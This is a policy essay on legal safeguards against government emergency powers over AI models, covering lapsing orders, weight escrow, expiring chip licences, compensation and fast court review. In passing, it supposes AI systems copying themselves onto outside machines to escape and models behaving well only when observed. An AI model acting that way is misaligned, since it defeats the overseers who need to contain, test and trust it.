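Suppose the NSA misses its deadline for 20 models, two of which are dangerous. Under Gottheimer's bill, developers could release all 20. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, the 18 safe models would have to wait. If delaying each safe model does 10 units of harm, the delays do 180 in total, so automatic approval is better only if the two dangerous releases do less than 90 each. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do far more harm than that, so refusal may be the better default for models with the most dangerous abilities.

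But an agency whose silence counts as refusal can block a company without giving reasons or doing any work. Gottheimer's rule gives the NSA a strong reason to finish on time, but it also gives developers a reason to send their documents late and wait for the deadline to pass. A legislature could address this by starting the review period only once the NSA has everything it needs. It would also have to pay for enough reviewers. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, so they could not easily take over if the NSA fell behind.

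His bill concerns unreleased models. For an emergency order, the default could depend on how easy a mistake is to repair. For example, if a judge has not ruled by day 7, a suspended model could stay offline for three more days, but officials would lose any permission to copy its weights or hold its engineers.

### What could officials restore?

A duty to reverse an order is most reliable when someone other than the officials it binds can check that they have obeyed it. The table gives the main cases.

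| What officials did | What they would have to do | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Took over computing power | Return control of the machines and restore saved work | The owner, within hours, though hidden software is harder to find |
| Cut off access to a model | Allow the developer to switch it back on | Any user, within minutes |
| Copied the weights | Delete every copy and stop using it | Nobody, with certainty |
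| Copied personal data | Delete the data and anything made from it | Auditors, but only for the databases they know about |
| Detained people | Release them | The detainees and their lawyers, immediately |

It is easy to test whether access has been restored, but "access" needs a precise definition. Fable 5, for instance, came back in July with a stricter filter. A law could require the government to lift every condition the lapsed order imposed, while leaving the developer free to keep its own safeguards.

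Copied data is harder to deal with because officials can make new things from it. If they train their own AI system on seized payment records, deleting the records leaves the system unchanged. The duty would also have to cover that system and any list of suspects it produced.

If officials had copied a model's weights, a legislature could borrow the ban on use from the surveillance act. Officials would have to delete their copy, and if they kept one anyway, the law would forbid them to run it or rely on its answers. A judge could enforce that ban when a prosecutor brought the model's output to court. If an intelligence agency ran the model secretly on its own machines, probably only a whistleblower or an inspector could expose it.

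Release from detention is easy to confirm, but it works only while the person is within reach, and the men in the Salvadoran prison were not. So a law requiring release after four days would also have to forbid officials from moving detainees out of the country before then.

### Keeping the weights in escrow

In escrow, a neutral third party holds something until an agreed condition is met. Businesses already use it for software. A supplier deposits its source code with the third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt.

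For a disputed model, the developer would encrypt a copy of the weights and deposit it with a custodian chosen by a court. The developer, the government and the court would each hold part of the key, and any two parts would open the copy. The government could not run the model unless the developer or the court agreed. If someone destroyed the developer's own copy, the developer and the court could recover the model without the government's consent.

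The parties can check a deposited copy with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the weights would almost certainly change the hash, so a matching hash shows that the custodian has returned the same model. A match does not show whether anyone made another copy, so escrow works best if officials accept a sealed deposit instead of taking the weights themselves.

Cryptographers have known how to split an encryption key in this way since 1979. Protecting the stored copy is harder, because it gives thieves another target. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated the technology for securing model weights as "medium", meaning it still needed significant effort before practical use. If a model is so dangerous that no custodian can guard it safely, a judge may have to choose between leaving it with the developer and allowing its deletion.

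### Chip licences that expire

An AI chip could also run only while it holds a valid digital licence. It would check the licence's signature and expiry date, and stop or slow down if nobody had renewed the licence. The chip would need a clock that its user could not turn back.

Such a licence could make a government takeover end by itself. Suppose officials receive a seven-day licence to use the 2,000 chips, and only a judge can renew it. If no judge does, the chips stop accepting the officials' work after day 7 and accept the owner's again, even if the officials do nothing.

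The same technology could be used against the chips' owner. If every company needed a monthly government licence to run its chips, officials could shut down a laboratory by not renewing its licence. Whether an expiring licence restrains the government therefore depends on who can renew it and who controls the chips when the licence expires.

These licences are not ready for use in an emergency. In preliminary estimates from 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of controls built into chips as "low", their category for ideas without working prototypes. They rated data-centre-level controls as "high", meaning no technical obstacle remains.

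Chip companies have since made some progress. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Lau and colleagues report that Congress was also considering whether to add text from the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. But confirming where a chip is is much easier than making it change hands on a set date.

A simpler version is already possible. Cloud companies routinely issue login credentials that expire, so a data centre could give officials accounts that stop working at noon on day 7. This would probably work while the company's own engineers ran the machines, but it would fail if federal agents occupied the building and replaced the software.

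### What could go wrong?

The most serious objection to automatic reversal is that it may restore a real danger. A judge might miss the deadline because the evidence is complicated, or because the government's only expert is still trying to contain the system. If the order lapses on day 7 and engineers have not fixed the fault, a dangerous model would automatically go back online without anyone deciding it was safe.

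A legislature could add an exception for threats to life, as Congress did for surveillance. But officials will say that almost every AI emergency threatens lives, so if they could invoke the exception themselves, the rule would rarely apply. A safer exception would require them to persuade a judge that restoring the model would probably cause death or serious injury, and would delay the reversal by only a few days at a time.

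Officials may also reissue an order that has lapsed. When the Commerce Department ended its controls on Anthropic's models in June, it reserved the right to reconsider. Italy's experience suggests that a deadline should come with a rule against reissuing the order. A law could bar a second order based on the same facts and require a judge to approve any order based on new facts before it takes effect.

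This rule would be difficult to apply to AI because developers often update their models, and an official could call a small update a new fact. Sometimes the official would be right, such as when an update gave a model a dangerous new ability. The judge would have to decide whether the new evidence concerned the danger itself or only showed that the model had been updated.

A deadline can also tempt officials to hurry. If they know they will lose the data centre on 8 March, they have a reason to copy everything in it by 7 March. An order that merely lapses may therefore cause more permanent harm than an open-ended one. Banning officials from using whatever they took would weaken the temptation. But they might use copied weights in secret, so the law would have to forbid copying weights until a judge had approved it.

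### Restoring access in stages

If an order lapses without a ruling, the law could restore access in stages. The developer could offer the model again on day 7 to customers it had already vetted, who might make up a quarter of its users, then to half of all users on day 10 and to everyone on day 14. Each stage would start automatically unless a judge stopped it.

The government would have another week to present its evidence, and engineers could watch for attacks while fewer people had access. But if the original order was unjustified, three quarters of users would needlessly go without the model for three more days and half for the following four, an average loss of 4.25 days per user.

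Restoring access in stages helps when the danger grows with the number of users, for example because a few of them may be criminals looking for a way past the safeguards. It helps little when access by a single user is enough to cause the harm. A model that can copy itself onto other machines could escape during the first stage, so a judge would have to decide whether anyone should regain access at all.

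Restoring things in stages also suits some cases better than others. The government could return a data centre one hall at a time, but it should not release wrongly detained people in groups over a week. A judge could still attach conditions to a release, such as regular reporting to the police.

### Paying for what cannot be restored

Compensation could cover some of the remaining loss. A statute could set the amount in advance, so the owner would not have to win a lawsuit or prove what would have happened without the order. AIG's shareholders lost because they could not prove the second of these.

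For example, the government could owe the market rental price for every hour it held someone's chips. At an invented price of $3 per chip per hour, using 2,000 chips for seven days would cost about $1 million. The Treasury could pay that within weeks, whether or not the order had been justified. Companies might then cooperate more readily in a real emergency, knowing that obeying would not ruin them. Customers who lost computing time would have to be paid too, since the owner might otherwise keep all the money.

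A fixed payment would do little to restrain officials, though. A government that wanted a model badly enough could copy its weights on day 1, let the order lapse on day 7 and treat the payment as a purchase price.

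## Could courts be made to rule within hours or days?

An automatic lapse is a useful check only if a judge can examine the order before the deadline. Under a law Congress has already passed, a federal judge has 24 hours to rule if the Treasury wants to take over a failing financial firm and the firm objects.

A legislature could write similar expedited review into an AI emergency law. But a judge who must rule quickly can rule badly, and the legislature would have to decide more than the deadline.

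### What a legislature would have to decide

Suppose officials want to take over a laboratory's data centre. A statute could require them to get a judge's consent first, or let them act and go before a judge the next day. Under the earlier formula with τ = 3 days, waiting a day for consent loses about 28% of the benefit of a justified takeover. If officials act first, an abusive takeover does about 28% of its harm before the judge rules.

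Officials can copy a model's weights in minutes, so a court has to review the copying before it happens. Pausing a model does damage more slowly, so officials could pause it at once and go to court the next day.

The statute must also specify who files the case. If the company has to sue, no judge will see an order that the company doesn't know about or is afraid to contest. Requiring the government to file puts every order before a judge, but it also lets the government choose the timing and give the first account of the facts.

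A judge might ask only whether officials had a reasonable basis for the order, or whether the danger was more likely real than not. The standard could rise over time, so that a reasonable basis might justify a three-day shutdown but a month-long one would require stronger proof.

The table shows how five existing or proposed procedures handle some of these choices.

| Procedure | Who goes to court | Does the measure wait? | Court's deadline |
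|---|---|---|---|
| US takeover of a financial firm | The government, if the firm objects | Yes, for up to 24 hours | 24 hours, after which the government wins automatically |
| EU takeover of a failing bank | Usually the investors, afterwards | No, unless national law requires a court's approval first | No fixed number of days |
| UK shutdown amendment (proposed) | The operator, afterwards | No | None |
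| EU measures against an AI model | The developer, afterwards | No, unless a judge suspends the measure | None |
| US TikTok law | TikTok, beforehand | Yes, for 270 days, whether or not a court has ruled | None |

### Twenty-four hours to take over a financial firm

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, lets the government wind up a large financial firm whose collapse would endanger the financial system. For most firms, two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must recommend the takeover. The treasury secretary then decides, in consultation with the president.

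If the firm's directors consent, the FDIC takes over without going to court. If they refuse, the secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington. A judge hears the firm's objections in secret and considers whether the firm is a financial company as the act defines one and whether it is in default or in danger of default. The judge can reject the secretary's findings on these two points only if they are arbitrary. The secretary must also find that the firm's failure would seriously harm financial stability and that no private rescue is available, but the judge does not review those findings.

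If the judge has not ruled after 24 hours, the petition is granted automatically. If the judge rejects it, the secretary can correct it and file again immediately. The firm can appeal within 30 days, but no court may suspend the takeover in the meantime. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition could go to prison for up to five years, because news of it might start a run on the firm.

The government has apparently never used this procedure, so nobody knows how a judge would cope with it. Several states challenged it as unconstitutional, but in 2015 the D.C. Circuit held that they couldn't sue because any harm to them was too speculative.

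A similar rule for compute would protect justified takeovers well, since an overworked judge could not block one by doing nothing. It would protect companies much less, because a judge who had doubts but no time to resolve them could let the 24 hours run out.

Courts could rule quickly on narrow questions. A judge could probably decide in a day whether an AI system had copied itself onto outside machines, if officials supplied the logs. It would take longer to decide whether the government needed the whole data centre or only part of it, but the company might most want to contest that question.

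The act also protects directors from shareholder lawsuits if they consent in good faith. With the same protection, directors of an AI laboratory would have good reason to consent, and then no judge would hear the case. AIG's board accepted the government's terms in 2008 even without such a statute.

In ordinary bank closures, by contrast, regulators take over the bank first, and the bank then has 30 days to sue. Regulators have closed hundreds of banks this way since 2008, including Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023. A judge who ruled a month later that a closure was unlawful could hardly put the bank back together.

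### Europe acts first and compensates later

The EU's bank resolution directive of 2014 lets member states require court approval before the takeover of a failing bank, provided the court acts quickly. Ireland requires approval from its High Court, which had already shown that it could move fast. On 23 December 2010, it approved an order giving the state control of Allied Irish Banks under a law that was only days old.

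If no court has to approve the takeover first, investors can challenge it afterwards. Their challenge does not suspend the takeover, and judges must presume, unless someone shows otherwise, that suspending it would be against the public interest. Judges must also base their own assessment on the authority's complex economic assessments. Even if they annul the decision, sales to buyers who acted in good faith can remain valid, and the investors then get only compensation.

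An independent valuer works out what the investors would have received if the bank had gone through ordinary insolvency. If the takeover left them worse off, a fund paid for by the banking industry makes up the difference. The owners of a solvent AI laboratory would have lost nothing to insolvency, so it would be fairer to base their compensation on the market value of what officials took.

European authorities used these rules on 7 June 2017, when the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for large failing banks, cancelled the existing shares in Spain's Banco Popular and sold the bank to Santander for one euro. The European Commission had to endorse the plan, and did so in less than two hours, before the markets opened.

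Investors argued that nobody could examine such a plan in that time. The EU's General Court disagreed, partly because Commission officials had followed the board's preparations. It dismissed the leading challenges in June 2022, almost five years after the sale. The valuer found that investors would have done no better in insolvency, so they received nothing. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that investors should have challenged the Commission's endorsement rather than the board's plan, which had no legal effect by itself. An AI law that requires two officials to agree should therefore specify whom a company has to sue.

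A Dutch case that predates the directive was much faster. On 1 February 2013 the finance minister expropriated the shareholders and some bondholders of SNS Reaal, a failing bank and insurance group. They had ten days to challenge the expropriation in the country's highest administrative court, which largely upheld it on 25 February. The minister had offered them no compensation, and it took until 2021 for another court to award the bondholders about €805 million.

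The Dutch law separated the question of whether a takeover may continue, which a court can decide quickly, from the question of its price, which can wait. This works for chips and bonds, whose value someone can eventually calculate, but less well for copied model weights.

### The UK's shutdown amendment

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting British ministers order the shutdown of data centres and AI systems. Some Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members supported him. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed such an order when a minister had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped cause a security or operational failure that posed a "catastrophic risk". That could mean large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale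 harm to human life.

The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House, but the shutdown would not have depended on a vote. The High Court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, added new ones, or ordered compensation.

These broad powers would have let a judge keep a dangerous model offline while reopening the rest of the data centre, and make the government compensate customers who had done nothing wrong. But the clause set no deadline for a ruling and did not suspend the shutdown in the meantime.

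The clause also had a gap in who could apply. It provided a route to the High Court when ministers used their enforcement powers, such as closing premises, because they suspected an operator was breaking the rules or about to. It didn't clearly provide one for an operator that obeyed the original shutdown order. That operator might have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, leaving it worse off than one that disobeyed.

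MPs debated the clause on 16 June alongside many other amendments (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). They voted on only three amendments that day (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), and Sobel's was not one of them. The bill then went to the House of Lords.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again there in September with a similar amendment, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea within weeks. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

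The objection is correct for a model running on American servers, but it is weaker for a system attacking British hospitals from a British data centre. In October the government tabled its own amendment, which is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

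### Suspending a measure under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models such as Claude. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and to fine developers that refuse.

The developer can ask the General Court to annul the measure, but filing the case does not suspend it. To have it suspended, the developer must apply separately to the court's president and show a plausible legal case, a risk of serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and a balance of interests in its favour. In urgent cases the president can suspend the measure before the Commission has replied, then reconsider once it has.

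Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A large laboratory would therefore struggle to show urgency even if the measure cost it millions of euros a day, though a start-up with a single model might succeed.

No EU court appears to have ruled on such a request under the AI Act, but cases under other technology laws suggest how long a ruling might take. In July 2023 Amazon asked the General Court to suspend a duty to publish a register of its advertisements. The court's president agreed on 27 September, about 12 weeks later. In March 2024 the vice-president of the EU's highest court overturned that decision because the public interest in the register outweighed the harm to Amazon. In a different case, ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, waited nearly three months before the president refused its request.

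With τ = 30 days, a ruling after 12 weeks could prevent only about 6% of the harm from an abusive measure. An immediate freeze could prevent far more, so a developer's best hope would be the court president's power to order one before the Commission replies.

National authorities can also order the withdrawal of some high-risk AI systems. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that it is unclear how they would enforce such an order against a system hosted outside the EU. Companies would challenge these orders in national courts, where waiting times vary.

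### TikTok: time to sue before the law takes effect

Congress used a different method against TikTok, the video app. A law that President Biden signed on 24 April 2024 gave TikTok's owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the American business. If it didn't sell by then, app stores and hosting companies that kept supporting TikTok would face heavy fines. Lawmakers feared that China could collect Americans' data or influence what they saw.

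The law sent all challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, skipping the district court. TikTok sued on 7 May, and both sides asked for a ruling by 6 December to leave time for Supreme Court review. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on that date. The Supreme Court heard argument on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law unanimously on 17 January, two days before the deadline.

The judges therefore ruled just before the measure caused most of its harm. The law did not require anyone to wait for their ruling, so if the Supreme Court had needed another week, the ban would have taken effect during its deliberations unless the justices had suspended it.

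A delay like this suits a danger that grows slowly. Congress was willing to leave TikTok running for nine months, but that would be too long to wait to stop an AI system that was copying itself. An AI law could instead delay only the irreversible part of an order. A deletion, for example, would have to wait ten days, or longer if a judge was still considering it.

TikTok went offline for less than a day on 18–19 January. On 20 January President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, although the law allowed only a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. He kept extending the pause until a deal transferred most of the American business to new owners in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

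Both chambers of Congress and every justice had accepted the measure, but the president suspended it. If the danger was real, Americans remained exposed to it for an extra year. Expedited review can stop officials from acting unlawfully, but it does little when they refuse to act. Few people can show that other people's continued use of an app has harmed them enough to sue, and the same might be true of an AI model that officials decline to shut down.

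### Would a fast court really examine the order?

Judicial review might restrain officials even if courts stay slow. Saffarini's *Judicial Review of Emergency Powers in Banking and Financial Regulation* (2025) argues that US financial regulators have used emergency powers too routinely since 2008. Investors who expect a rescue take greater risks, which makes the next crisis more likely. Saffarini thinks a stronger threat of losing in court would encourage regulators to save these powers for genuine emergencies.

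Skinner (2025) gives some support to the complaint in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*. Congress intended the cap on deposit insurance to limit sweeping guarantees like the one Silicon Valley Bank's depositors received.

Yet that example also shows a weakness in Saffarini's argument. The depositors got their money, so the people most directly affected had no reason to sue. A company harmed by an AI order would usually be willing to challenge it. But an order that favoured one company, for example by giving it priority on scarce chips, might go unchallenged, because its rivals might never learn why their own deliveries were late.

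One of the cases that Menon cites in Saffarini's favour was decided more than a year after the action it challenged. In December 2014 a council of regulators labelled the insurer MetLife important to the whole financial system, which brought stricter supervision. In March 2016 a judge cancelled the label because the council had ignored the cost to MetLife and had confused exposure to a crisis with vulnerability to one. A government that planned to issue many AI orders might learn from such a defeat, but the defeat would not matter to one that needed only a single copy of a model.

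Menon doubts that judges can do better under time pressure. He notes that delaying a financial rescue by a day or two can cause a collapse, and that judges often lack the expertise to question regulators. Judges also have a long record of deferring to the government. Legal History Blog's *Tyler on Judicial Review during Emergencies* (2023) summarises research by the legal scholar Amanda Tyler, who finds that the Supreme Court has regularly allowed the government wide discretion in emergencies, from Lincoln's blockade to the mass incarceration of Japanese Americans in the Second World War.

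The wartime cases also show the danger of relying on the government's evidence. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for refusing to leave his home area. A judge threw out the conviction in 1984 after finding that the government had knowingly withheld evidence that undermined its claim of military necessity. The justices had taken about two months after the hearing to decide, and more time would not have helped them much without that evidence.

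Courts do not always defer, however. LeClercq (2022), in *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration*, defends judges' role in reviewing emergency measures and notes that the Supreme Court blocked the Biden administration's workplace vaccine and masking rules in January 2022. An appeals court had already frozen the rules on 6 November 2021, one day after the government published them, but another court lifted that freeze in December.

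The government had estimated that these rules would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. If it was right about both the estimate and the law, a court that acted within a day helped to block a justified measure that would have saved thousands of lives. The justices thought Congress had never given the agency such broad power, and they could reach that conclusion without deciding how many lives the rules would save.

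A judge can decide overnight whether a statute permits officials to copy weights, but whether a model is dangerous enough to shut down is a technical question that most judges would need help to answer quickly. In the TikTok case, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he could not be as certain as he would like after only a few days, although the case was more than eight months old and its central questions were legal.

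### Standing panels, cleared advocates and technical experts

A legislature could prepare the court before an emergency. A standing panel of perhaps six judges could take turns on call, and each would have a security clearance and basic training in how AI models work. The US surveillance court already has judges who can act at short notice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unprepared judge who rules after one day is right 60% of the time, and one who spends a second day finding an expert is right 75% of the time. With τ = 3 days, the one-day judge prevents about 43% of the harm from abusive orders and the two-day judge about 38%, so the gain in accuracy doesn't make up for the delay. A prepared panel that was right 75% of the time after one day would prevent about 54%. It would also wrongly block 25% of justified orders, compared with 40% for the one-day judge.

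Judges on a small panel may grow too trusting of the government if they mostly hear from it. Advocates with security clearance could reduce this problem. In Britain, these "special advocates" can see secret evidence and argue against the government on behalf of the person affected. Once they have seen the evidence, they normally can't discuss the case with that person without permission.

This restriction would be especially awkward in an AI case, because an advocate might need the developer's engineers to confirm a mistake in a secret test report. The statute could let the advocate question one or two engineers with security clearances, who would be barred from telling their managers what they saw. The company should also get a summary detailed enough for it to answer the main allegation. In 2009 Britain's highest court required similar disclosure to terrorism suspects who had been placed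 under strict restrictions.

Since 2015 the US surveillance court has kept a list of outsiders with security clearances, some of them technical experts, who can advise it on new or significant legal questions. But its judges can decide that a case doesn't need an outside adviser. For AI orders, Congress could require an outside advocate from the first hour.

Some secrecy rules would prevent even a well-prepared court from acting as a check. In September the British government proposed new powers to make organisations stop using a supplier's technology on national-security grounds. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that ministers could withhold their reasons, skip consulting the supplier and forbid the organisation to reveal that the order exists. An AI company could lose a customer without ever learning that there was an order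 to challenge. If the government had to file every such order with the panel, an advocate could at least argue the absent supplier's side.

British terrorism law offers a workable timetable. A minister who wants to restrict a suspect's movements normally needs a judge's permission first. In an urgent case the minister can act alone but must refer the decision to the court immediately, and a judge must begin considering it within seven days. The judge first asks only whether the decision is "obviously flawed", and a fuller review follows.

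Seven days is too long for many AI orders, but the two stages could be shorter. Within 24 hours, a judge might check that the order had a legal basis and some supporting evidence, and that officials had preserved the weights. Within ten days, the panel could examine the danger and whether a milder measure would contain it. If the judge missed the first deadline, officials could keep a suspended model offline but would have to leave the data and weights untouched.

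Technical experts could do some of their work between the two stages. Evidence about a model is often easier to test than evidence about a person's intentions. If officials claim that a prompt makes a model write a working cyberattack, an expert could try the same prompt in a secure laboratory that evening, then try it on older models that nobody has proposed to shut down. Testing a claim that a model behaves well only when observed would take much longer.

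Courts already use outside experts in other fields. In England, judges hearing ship collision cases can sit with experienced mariners who advise them on seamanship. Neutral advisers on advanced AI would be harder to find, because many people who understand the newest models work for the developer, one of its competitors or the government. The panel could appoint two advisers with different backgrounds, make them disclose their financial interests, and show both sides any unclassified advice.

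The panel would also need practice, since it might go years without a real case. Sobel's amendment would have made data centres hold regular emergency exercises. Judges, advocates and experts could join similar exercises, and officials could include deliberately unjustified orders to see whether the panel noticed.
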